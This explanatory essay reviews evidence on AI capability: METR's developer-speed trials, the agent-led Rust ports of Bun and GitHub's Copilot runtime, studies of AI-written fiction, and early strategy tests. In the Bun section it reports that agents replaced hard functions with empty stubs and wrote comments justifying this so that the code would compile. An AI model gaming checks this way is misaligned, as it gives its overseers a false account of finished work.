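In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR measured how AI affected programmers' speed rather than the quality of AI's solutions. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of about five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, each typically taking about two hours. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

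Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting the rest.

The best models at the time could solve around half of SWE-bench Verified, so the result surprised METR too. The later study with maintainers makes it somewhat less surprising. These developers had to meet their own projects' standards, and they knew the code so well that explaining a task to an AI could take longer than doing it.

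Critics replied that most of the developers had little practice with Cursor. The only one with more than 50 hours' experience did work faster with it, though a single developer is weak evidence. METR warned that the result might not hold for less experienced programmers, unfamiliar code or later models.

A second trial began later in 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

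METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they did not want to do that work without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone finishes three two-hour tasks in the same two hours, each still appears to have taken two hours, though the output has tripled. METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

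The 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence of how AI affected developers' speed in early 2025, but it is poor evidence for late 2026. That the developers misjudged their own speed is still relevant, because many reports of large gains rely on people's estimates of the time they saved.

### Two very large ports

In 2026, engineers used agents for projects thousands of times larger than a SWE-bench task. The two best documented are ports to Rust, meaning that an existing program was rewritten in Rust while keeping its behaviour. Rust's compiler rejects many programs that would misuse memory. Jarred Sumner, whose company Anthropic bought in December 2025, ported Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. GitHub ported the runtime of its programming assistant Copilot, the software that manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to language models.

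| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Approach | Everything at once | One part at a time |
| Cost of the models | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineers' estimate without AI | Three people for a year | A whole team for one to two years |

The estimates in the last row come from the engineers who led the ports, and nobody can check them. They may be too low. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one then needs too. Few features can be added to the old program during an 11-day port.

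### How Sumner ported Bun

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes spending about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the patterns of the Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other copies of Claude then worked out how long each piece of memory in every data structure in the program has to exist, information that Rust requires and Zig does not. Sumner decided that the new code should follow the old almost line for line and leave improvements for later.

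After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448, with up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 running at a time. Whenever one copy wrote code, at least two others checked it for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. After the translation, none of the code worked yet. Splitting the program into about 100 parts produced roughly 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. They then worked through Bun's tests until all of them passed.

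When Sumner saw a recurring problem, he usually changed the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand. Early on, the agents undid one another's work by using the same version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when they had to make the program compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify it. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped within hours.

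The old program served as the specification, and the main check was the existing test suite. The Bun team had written the tests in TypeScript, so they could run against both versions. On Linux, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. He also read much of the new code alongside the original before merging it on 14 May 2026.

### What happened to Bun afterwards

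By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line in the Zig version both added a file to a list and checked the result. The equivalent Rust check runs only in the version that developers use for testing, so that version worked, but the one users received never added the file.

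Another fault occurred because an agent had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit. No test had covered a project that large, so passing 1.4 million checks did not guarantee the same behaviour.

Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since June. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which is independent evidence that supports the claim that Anthropic was using it.

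The first stable release of the Rust version came on 20 August, more than 15 weeks after the port began. Bun (2026) lists more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3 and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 fixed issues in the October release. These counts show that development continued quickly, but not how many faults remain or how many of the fixed ones came from the port.

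In *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a migration log on the Japanese blog エンジニアノート, a user reports that moving two existing projects to Bun 1.4 broke them in four places, all of which needed only small edits.

Other users were less happy. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, describes a series of broken promises as the release slipped from 7 July to late August. By then the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes), and in one month its bot made 15,800 commits (saved changes) while Sumner made 790. Someone still has to decide which proposed changes are worth having, and writing code faster does not make that easier.

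Critics also questioned whether the port was finished. One commenter in a forum discussion of *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a post by Zig's creator Andrew Kelley, argued that a normal rewrite ends with code in the new language's natural style. The commenter said Bun had paid about $160,000 for Zig code in Rust's syntax and would have to pay again to clean it up. Sumner had planned that clean-up from the start. In July about 4% of the code was still marked "unsafe", which means the compiler cannot guarantee that it uses memory correctly. This was partly because Bun relies on libraries in other languages. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, citing the guide, the trial run and the reviewers. Both sides may be right, since a well-run project can produce code that is hard to maintain.

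### How GitHub rebuilt its runtime

GitHub wanted a Copilot runtime that other programs could include without also including the system that runs TypeScript. Toub, the engineer who led the port to Rust, argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was too expensive before agents.

The agents replaced the old code piece by piece in 128 pull requests, so the product was part TypeScript and part Rust throughout the port. The existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole product as a user would, ran against the new parts the whole time (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). Toub split the work on the part that manages sessions among 15 agent sessions, each with its own copy of the code. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the port, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Users could therefore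 run into a fault in a new part within days, when few other changes could have caused it. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) also lists human review among the safeguards.

GitHub advertised the port of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. Toub spent about three weeks of his own time on the port, and no human read all 800,000 lines.

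In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast when it ran as a separate program and 6 to 21 times as fast when built into another program, though users still have to switch the built-in mode on. The steady releases are good evidence that the product kept working. Neither the benchmarks nor the releases are much evidence of how easily people will be able to change code that nobody has read in full.

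### Porting a program and designing a new one

When agents port a program, they can use the old version to answer almost every question about what the new one should do. If the clinic already had a booking system, the agents could find out how late a patient may cancel by reading the old code or running it. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code add-on that uses the old program systematically. It runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results, then deliberately puts faults into the new program to check that the tests catch them.

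When a clinic gets a new system, someone has to decide how late a patient may cancel, and the clinic may change its mind after seeing the first version. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes new software harder for agents to build, because nobody can fully verify the result in advance. Even when agents port an existing program, they tend to miss its undocumented behaviour.

Porting code involves more than copying it. To translate Bun, the agents had to work out which part of the program was responsible for each piece of memory, which the Zig code often left implicit. They also had to split one large unit into about 100 without creating circular dependencies. These are hard problems, but a compiler or a test could show whether the agents had solved them.

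Carlini's compiler, the 100,000-line program from February 2026, was written from scratch rather than ported, so it is better evidence that agents can build a large new system. But the agents could again check their work, because C has a detailed published standard, large collections of tests and several existing compilers to compare with. Few clients of software companies can provide anything similar.

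### The four properties of depth in programming

The best agents can now complete long chains of dependent steps, provided that mistakes become visible along the way. Bun's agents made thousands of linked repairs to turn code that did not compile into a working program. METR's 27-hour time horizon also suggests this, and it is based on many tasks rather than one celebrated project.

Agents can also keep a very large program consistent, at least when people have decided its structure and a compiler and tests enforce it. The faults in Bun appeared in areas that those checks did not cover. A program without good tests would probably have had many more.

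On well-defined problems, AI's skill is at or near the top of the human range, as the 2025 contest result shows. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. No similar comparison exists between AI and the best designers of large systems.

The evidence is weakest for open-ended judgement. In both ports, people decided that the program was worth porting, chose the language and method, and noticed when the agents were meeting a goal in a useless way. METR's maintainers found poor judgement in small changes made by 2025 models, though newer models may have improved. No case yet shows agents settling unclear requirements, designing a large system to meet them and then maintaining it for years. The Rust versions of Bun and Copilot are only months old, and how long it takes to change them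 in 2028 will be better evidence of their design than any test they have passed so far.

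## Can AI write a novel as well as a good novelist?

No test suite can check whether a novel is good, so people have to read it, which takes each reader several hours. Most tests of AI fiction avoid this by using stories of a few pages, showing readers passages instead of whole books, or having another AI model do the reading.

### What a novel demands

Suppose Ruth, a bookkeeper, narrates a novel. In chapter 2 she hides a letter from her sister in the piano stool, and in chapter 30 the sister finds it.

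The facts have to agree, so Ruth cannot have sold the piano stool in chapter 12. Readers should remember the letter well enough to see why the sisters quarrel, but they shouldn't have spent 28 chapters waiting for the quarrel. The author must either plan the quarrel before writing chapter 2 or add the letter later. By chapter 30 Ruth should have changed, and readers should be able to say which events changed her. Her narration has to hold their interest for 300 pages, and if she becomes more honest, it probably should too.

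A program that looks for contradictions could catch the missing piano stool. It might also flag that Ruth avoids every argument in chapter 3 but starts one in chapter 28, though that change may be the point of the book. Removing contradictions is therefore only part of making a novel coherent.

A novel of 80,000 words is about 110,000 tokens, or some 55 GPT-3 context windows. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of words. If every 100 words add one fact that later text could contradict, a 2,000-word story has 20 such facts, which make 190 pairs, and the novel has 800, which make 319,600 pairs. The novel is 40 times as long but has nearly 1,700 times as many pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, so the real risk grows more slowly, but the novelist still has far more to keep track of.

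Context window size is no longer the main obstacle. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models from 2025 write whole books. The smallest context window among them held about 131,000 tokens, and four held a million or more. But a model can overlook something even when the whole draft is in its window. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) points out that models use information less reliably when it is far back or in the middle of a long input.

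### From GPT-3 to planned stories

Branwen found that GPT-3 wrote poems worth showing far more often than GPT-2 did, but a poem fits easily into GPT-3's context window, so this improvement isn't evidence of how well it handles a plot. In longer text, GPT-3 could lose track within a few pages, as it did with the dead headmaster in nostalgebraist's Harry Potter sample.

On very short stories, GPT-3 was already close to human writers. Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023), in *The Next Chapter*, gave it two or three example stories and the opening or idea of a new one. Three online workers rated each story from 1 to 5. On five-sentence stories, GPT-3 scored 4.43 for coherence and 3.57 for interest, while human writers scored 4.58 and 3.77. On ten-sentence stories, GPT-3 was ahead, with 4.67 and 3.47 against 4.22 and 2.97. But the second comparison was unfair to the human writers because the researchers had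 cut the human stories off after ten sentences, often before the ending.

Longer stories needed a plan. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *DOC*, built a system that writes a detailed outline and then makes the text follow it:

1. A version of GPT-3 turns a premise of 30 to 60 words into a setting, a list of characters and a short outline.
2. It splits each item of the outline into smaller events, usually two or three, and then splits those again. For each new event it proposes several candidates, and the system discards those that repeat earlier events or come in the wrong order.
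3. OPT-175B, an open model from Meta about the size of GPT-3, drafts a passage for each of the smallest events. Its prompt includes the relevant characters, a summary of the story so far, the end of the last passage and the next event.
4. While OPT-175B writes, a much smaller model raises the probability of words that fit the current event. This push starts at zero and gets stronger until the passage has covered the event.

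In one example, the premise is that a woman who never wants to marry meets a man who seems perfect. In the outline, Jenna falls in love with Brian, decides to marry him, overhears him talking to his former girlfriend and leaves him. In the finished story, she throws the ring into a fire pit. The system planned the break-up before it wrote the first meeting, so the early scenes could lead up to it. The stories averaged about 3,500 words, and the model could process at most a fifth of that at a time.

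Yang and colleagues compared DOC with Re3, an earlier system of theirs that planned only three points per story. To reduce noise, they showed raters pairs of 1,000- to 1,500-word passages from 20 stories instead of the whole stories. Three raters judged each pair, and they found 67.6% of DOC's passages coherent, compared with 45.1% of Re3's, and 60.1% interesting, compared with 39.4%.

These percentages depend on which system DOC was compared with. DOC's coherence score rose to 80.8% when the other passage came from a simpler system with no detailed plan. None of the passages came from human authors, so the test shows that planning helped but not how good the stories were.

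DOC's stories also followed their outlines only loosely. The smallest events in an outline appeared in or next to the passages meant to contain them 58.5% of the time, compared with 37.8% without the smaller model's guidance. Stronger guidance made the text narrow and repetitive. Characters sometimes changed name or sex, and one mistake in an outline could cause several more in the story.

In another test, people spent up to 15 minutes editing the outlines before the systems wrote the stories. They felt that DOC gave them more control in 80% of the sessions, and that Re3 did in 5%. A good story written this way is partly the work of the person who edited the outline. Any AI novel that a person has outlined raises the question of how much of it is that person's work, because the outline is much of what writing a novel requires.

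### Readers and short stories in 2026

*Bot or not*, a Villanova University study published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026, compared short stories by people and by ChatGPT. In its first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories. People had written three of them. The other three were AI-generated versions of these, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). The researchers told half the readers that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true.

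Readers rated the AI stories as better written and more absorbing. But they gave a story higher ratings if they believed a person had written it. The highest ratings went to AI stories labeled as human-written, as the news agency dpa reports in *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

In two further experiments, 905 other adults read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each, but did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. The psychologist Deena Weisberg, one of the researchers, told dpa that people underestimate AI because they assume that creative writing needs human qualities such as emotional understanding and lived experience. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), a radio report from 2 December,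 covers the same study, so it is not independent evidence.

With 1,682 readers, the study can measure precisely how people reacted to these six texts, but its three pairs of stories give a much less precise estimate of how ChatGPT compares with human authors in general. Even if neither were better on average, the AI version would win all three pairs one time in eight. A different choice of human stories might have reversed the result.

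Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi used far more stories in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026). They took 100 stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models write 20 each. Readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing their source.

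Of the 11 qualities rated, the AI stories scored significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, and there was no significant difference on the other nine. Even those two differences are doubtful, because testing 11 qualities gives 11 chances of a significant result by luck, and neither would be significant after a strict correction for this. The safest conclusion is that people found the two sets of stories about equally good. But the human authors were mostly hobbyists, so the study doesn't show how AI compares with good novelists.

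In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from creative writing programmes and three AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Other people with training in writing compared the passages in pairs without knowing the source. When the AI systems had only instructions and examples, these expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers had mixed opinions.

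The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. This time the expert readers preferred the AI passages, strongly for their likeness to the author's style and more narrowly for quality. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés that made the earlier passages sound like AI, so the experts' first verdict was partly a reaction to a default style that training can change. But the test required imitating an award-winning author's style rather than inventing one, and 450 words is less than two pages of a novel.

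### Why short stories are weak evidence about novels

A short story can show that a model writes sentences people enjoy and holds their attention for ten minutes, and a novel requires both. If readers had found the AI stories dull or confused, that would have been a strong reason to expect poor novels. The stories' success is weaker evidence that AI can write good novels, because most of what makes a novel hard to write does not arise in a story of a few pages.

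In a short story, Ruth's letter could turn up within minutes of being hidden, while readers still remember where it was, and Ruth needs to change only once, if at all. In a novel, a narrator's favourite phrase may be charming on page 3 and unbearable by page 200, and rating a short story cannot test for this.

The Villanova stories are weaker evidence still, because AI produced its versions from human originals. The human writers had already found a subject, and perhaps a situation and an ending too. Rewriting a story takes skill, but it leaves out much of the work of deciding what to write. A novelist who starts with an idea has no original to work from, and may not discover until the third draft which character the book is about.

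### AI judges prefer AI stories

Human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers have AI models rate fiction instead. Tutone and colleagues tested whether this works by giving a large open model the same 200 stories, again without saying who wrote them. The table shows average scores on five of the 11 qualities.

| Quality | Human stories, rated by people | AI stories, rated by people | Human stories, rated by AI | AI stories, rated by AI |
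|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

The AI judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. It gave all 100 of them a perfect score for creativity, so those scores don't show which were best or worst.

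The AI judge also agreed little with people about which human stories were good. Tutone and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the stories in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The AI's ratings were therefore a weak guide to which stories people would find detailed, and no guide to which ones would surprise them.

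The study used only one AI judge, so its results may not hold for others. A judge that compares two stories directly might also avoid giving everything full marks. But anyone who uses an AI judge to compare AI novels with human ones would first have to show that it is not biased toward AI text. The bias matters less when AI systems wrote all the stories, as in most tests of novel-length fiction, because it may then raise all the scores about equally.

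### Books averaging 49,000 words

Shetty and colleagues used AI models to write 325 fiction and non-fiction books, to find out whether software could tell which model had written each one. The books averaged 49,000 words, though those by Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 88,000, the same as the human books in the comparison. Each model first wrote an outline, then wrote the book piece by piece, using the outline, a running summary and the previous piece. The books cost about $530 in total, or $1.63 each.

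Volunteers rated ten of the books, one from each model, based on five passages per book. Only four of the ten were labelled as fiction. On a scale from 1 to 5, the books averaged 3.8 for overall coherence, 3.5 for engagement and 3.3 for complexity. Readers can judge the prose from five passages, but they can hardly tell whether a letter hidden in chapter 2 matters to the plot in chapter 30.

The volunteers also agreed very little, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shetty and colleagues blame this on the subjective questions and the length of the books, and note that 70% of the ratings were within one point of each other. But most ratings on a five-point scale will be close together if nearly everyone answers 3, 4 or 5.

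Low agreement doesn't make ratings useless if there are enough of them. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* readers when one reader has reliability *r*:

```
reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

If *r* is roughly 0.17, the average rating from ten readers per book has a reliability of 0.67, and the average from 20 has a reliability of 0.80. These ten books therefore have too few ratings to rank the models, let alone compare them with novelists.

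### Stories of 20 and 100 pages

*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes Magnet, a system that writes stories without a fixed outline. Each character is a separate AI agent with its own personality and aims. At every step the agents propose their next actions, and a critic sends back proposals that are vague, repetitive or out of character. A narrator, Claude Opus 4.7, picks the best actions and writes a paragraph. Magnet also keeps a running record of the story's current facts, such as whether a character has revealed a letter.

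This method kept the story moving, but not always in a clear direction. After about 15 steps with the same goal, the characters began to repeat themselves, so Magnet drops any goal they have not reached by then. After about 40 steps, the goals became similar, so Magnet moves the story into a new area, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family. A novelist might make the same move, but would usually want the family conflict to grow out of the one at work. Changing the area because of a step count adds variety but does not create that connection.

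Ho and colleagues tested five stories of 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and five of 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words) from each system. Two AI judges listed problems in the whole story, in five random sections and in five random sentences, and scored each level out of 100. The table gives the results for the 100-page stories. The single model was Claude Opus 4.7 without any of Magnet's additions, and StoryBox and StoryWriter are other multi-agent systems.

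| System | Problems listed | Average score for all levels | Score for the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 200.7 | 71.0 | 81.5 |
| StoryBox | 105.4 | 78.7 | 86.2 |
| StoryWriter | 106.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Magnet | 86.4 | 79.6 | 80.0 |

Magnet had the fewest problems and the highest average score. But when the judges scored the story as a whole, which matters most for a novel, Magnet came below StoryBox and slightly below the single model. With five stories per system, a gap as small as the one between Magnet and the single model means little. The judges' two methods also gave conflicting results for whole stories. They listed about half as many problems with Magnet's as with StoryBox's but scored Magnet's lower.

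The researchers checked a sample of the judges' comments, without knowing which system had written each story, and agreed with 82.5% to 85% of the listed problems. This is good evidence that the judges weren't inventing faults. It is less informative about faults they missed, and it doesn't show that a human editor would have ranked the systems in the same order. The test also included no stories written by humans.

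### Keeping track of what characters know

Consistency is the part of novel writing where AI systems have the clearest results. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* introduces NarraWorld, a memory for AI writers. In its example, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and while he is away Mara moves it into a hollow book. A simple memory stores only the latest location, so when Leo comes back, the AI writer may send him straight to the book. NarraWorld records both where the key is and where Leo thinks it is, so Leo opens the drawer, finds it empty and asks Mara.

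The system stores facts about the world and each character's beliefs separately. It also keeps separate lists of unresolved developments and ways they might continue. It groups events into scenes and plotlines, so it can look up a betrayal spread over ten chapters as one development and still find the small acts that led to it. Before each new passage, a planner identifies what the passage depends on. Rewriting the betrayal, for instance, also requires information about the relationships it would damage.

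In one test, each system extended five story openings to 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words, three times per opening. GPT-5 wrote the text for every system, and another AI model scored it out of 100. NarraWorld averaged 90.2. GPT-5 scored 85.0 when given the full text of the story so far, and 69.6 when given only an outline, a summary and the previous chapter. NarraWorld's score fell to 81.1 when the researchers removed the grouping of events into plotlines, and to 86.0 when they removed the characters' beliefs.

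Human readers also judged complete stories from this test, which makes the result stronger evidence than a score from AI judges alone. They gave NarraWorld 84.5, the next-best memory system 80.5 and GPT-5 with the full text 80.1. The readers agreed moderately with the AI judge (rank correlation 0.55). On a separate set of stories, readers found about equally few contradictions with NarraWorld and with the full text.

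AI systems can now produce stories of 40,000 words or more that are consistent enough for people to read to the end and rate well. In 2022, characters in DOC's stories still changed names within 3,500 words. But every story in the test came from an AI system. The average score of 84.5 would be much more informative if the same readers had also scored a few human novels, since a human average of 70 would put the AI stories ahead and one of 95 would put them behind.

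### What a blind test of whole novels would take

None of these studies had readers compare complete AI and human novels without knowing which was which. That comparison would answer the question most directly, and without it there is no good evidence that AI can write a novel as well as a good novelist. There is also no good evidence that the best systems of late 2026 can't, because most published tests used models from 2025 or the first half of 2026.

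The time it takes to read novels is not enough to explain the gap. At 250 words a minute, an 80,000-word novel takes about 5 hours and 20 minutes to read. If ten people each read 20 AI novels and 20 human ones, that is 400 readings and about 2,130 hours. The professionals METR timed on software tasks spent even longer in total, so a research group could run a study of this size.

Choosing the books would be harder than paying the readers. The human novels should be good ones, since beating the average self-published manuscript would be a much smaller achievement, and publishers should have accepted but not yet released them, so that nobody recognises them. If someone generates 50 AI novels and submits the best, the test measures that person's taste as well as the model, so the researchers should report how many novels were thrown away, as Branwen did with poems. They should also report who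 wrote the outline and how much anyone edited the text.

The questions put to readers would have to suit the length of a novel. Readers could say where they would have stopped if nobody were paying them, which would measure how long the book held their attention. They could also explain why the main character acts differently at the end, and other readers could check whether the explanations match one another and the text. Ratings of the prose on a few sample pages would not measure whether the novel holds attention or whether the character's change makes sense.

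### Enjoyment, sales, craft and originality

People who disagree about AI novels are often using different standards. The evidence that AI can match human writers is strongest when the standard is enjoyment. Ordinary readers liked AI short stories at least as much as human ones in the Villanova study, and readers gave good ratings to long stories written with NarraWorld's memory. But labeling a story as AI-written can affect how much people enjoy it, because part of what they enjoy seems to be the belief that someone wrote the story for them. Whether a publisher may hide that a novel is AI-written is an ethical question, but the answer could change how much readers enjoy the same text.

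Sales depend on price, advertising and the author's name as well as on quality. Shetty and colleagues, citing the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, describe AI-ghostwritten books as typically low-quality fakes that deceive customers and take sales from real books. The model costs $1.63 per book, so a seller who earns $2 per copy recovers that cost with the first sale. Sellers can therefore make money from hundreds of books that almost nobody finishes, so total sales of AI fiction would be poor evidence that any of it is good. Repeat purchases by readers who knew what they were buying would be much better evidence.

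Marketplace reports that authors have lost traditional publishing deals, or had books withdrawn from sale, after accusations of using AI. One case it links to involves a $2 million deal, and the author denies the accusation. If such an accusation is true, professional editors thought a partly AI-written book was worth publishing until they learned how it was made, though AI may have written anything from a few paragraphs to the whole draft. If it is false, the case shows only that people in publishing can't reliably recognise AI text either.

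An editor or another novelist would look at craft, such as whether a scene is needed and whether the dialogue implies more than it states. Trained readers are better placed to judge this, and in a 2025 study they strongly preferred human passages until the researchers fine-tuned the model. Some people who read the Villanova stories online complained that the AI versions state their theme almost at once and keep repeating it, while the human ones leave readers to work it out. Stories with an explicit theme are easy to follow, which may be one reason a large sample of paid readers rated them highly. Both groups could be right about the same story, and an average score would hide their disagreement.

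Originality is the hardest of the four to measure. The AI books that Shetty and colleagues produced score close to human ones on counts of repeated phrases, but such counts can miss a familiar story told in new wording. Tutone and colleagues found that automatic measures of this kind have almost no relation to what people consider original or creative. One of them, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text's wording already appears on the web, and its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was only 0.07.

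Imitation is a further problem. A model trained on one author's complete works can produce passages that experts like, but the style is that author's. Human novelists also learn by imitation, and much successful genre fiction follows a formula closely, so imitation counts against a novel only if the standard is originality. Tutone and colleagues also cite research suggesting that writing becomes more alike when people use language models. Readers would not notice this sameness in a single AI novel, so researchers would need to give the same readers several novels from one system and ask whether the later ones still surprised them.

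## Can language models plan and compete as well as skilled strategists?

A strategy game ends with a winner, so no panel of readers has to judge the players, but the result depends on the opponents. A model that beats nine other models at poker may lose to a good amateur, and most published tests match models only against each other.

Strategic reasoning means choosing a course of action over many moves while others choose theirs and may hide what they know. It includes planning, which is enough to find a way through a fixed maze, but it requires more because an opponent who guesses a plan can act to defeat it.

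### A price war between two kiosks

Ana and Ben sell the same drinks on the same beach. Each sets a price every morning without seeing the other's. The table shows Ana's profit for the day, and Ben's works the same way.

| | Ben charges a high price | Ben charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| Ana charges a high price | $30 | $10 |
| Ana charges a low price | $40 | $20 |

On any single day, Ana earns $10 more by charging the low price, whatever Ben does. Ben has the same reason to charge less, so they each earn $20 when they could have each earned $30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

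Now suppose they compete for ten days, and Ben starts high and then copies Ana's price from the day before. If Ana always charges the low price, she earns $40 on the first day and $20 on each of the other nine, for a total of $220. If she always charges the high price, she earns $300. The low price is better if she looks only one day ahead, but over ten days it earns her $80 less. She earns the most, $310, by cutting her price only on the last day, when Ben has no chance to respond.

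This plan relies on a guess about Ben. If he always charges the high price, Ana should undercut him every day and earn $400. If he always charges the low price, she should too. She can find out by starting high and watching what he does, which costs her only $10 if he always charges the low price. Ben may be reasoning about Ana in the same way. If he expects her to cut her price on day ten, he may cut his on day nine.

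### GPT-3 in psychology experiments

None of GPT-3's original tests involved an opponent. The best early evidence of how it made decisions is in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), where Binz and Schulz described 12 short situations to it and asked a question about each. It answered six correctly and made mistakes that people commonly make on the other six.

In one vignette, Binz and Schulz described four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7, and asked GPT-3 which to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, though most people choose A and 4. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. The puzzle is famous, so GPT-3 may have seen the answer in training.

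A strategy has to cover every situation that might arise, including those an opponent creates. A vignette supplies the relevant facts and ends with the answer, so even a correct answer that doesn't rely on memory is not a strategy. In the kiosk game, each day can turn out in four ways, so Ana could face 349,525 different histories over the ten mornings. Knowing what to charge on the first morning settles only one of these cases, but a full strategy sets a price for all of them. Ben's rule of copying yesterday's price does this in one sentence.

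Binz and Schulz therefore also gave GPT-3 newly generated tasks with repeated choices. In one, it chose between two slot machines after seeing four sample results, and had either one choice or six. GPT-3 did slightly better than people overall, falling an average of 2.72 points short of the best choice, compared with 3.24 for people. But people were more willing to try the machine they knew less about when they had six choices left than when they had one, because they could still use what they learned. Psychologists call this directed exploration, and GPT-3 showed no sign of it. A player who doesn't explore this way would not give up $10 to find out what kind of rival Ben is.

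GPT-3 also did badly on a test of cause and effect involving substances in wine casks. In one version, substance A causes both B and C, so adding B by hand should not affect C. In another, B causes A, which causes C, so adding B should produce more C. GPT-3 made the same predictions in both versions. This matters for strategy because players have to know what their moves will cause.

GPT-3 did well in a game about trading with aliens on two planets. Its choices suggested that it took account of how likely each spaceship was to reach its destination, instead of just repeating the last choice that had been rewarded. Binz and Schulz warned that such success might reflect how easy the classic experiments are more than GPT-3's ability.

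### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves, which all take effect at once. There are no dice, and nothing forces players to keep their promises. A player needs allies to win, and usually has to abandon at least one of them.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, a Meta system that played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It scored 25.8% on average, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Turns lasted five minutes, which left less time for negotiation than in many serious games.

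A separate planning system, not the language model, chose Cicero's moves. It used the board position and the conversations to predict what each player would probably do, then searched for a good response. It kept its predictions close to how people play, because a plan that assumes perfectly calculating allies fails with human ones. The language model then wrote messages that fitted the chosen moves. Cicero's score is therefore good evidence that a combined system can negotiate and win against people, but it is no evidence of how well a language model plays on its own.

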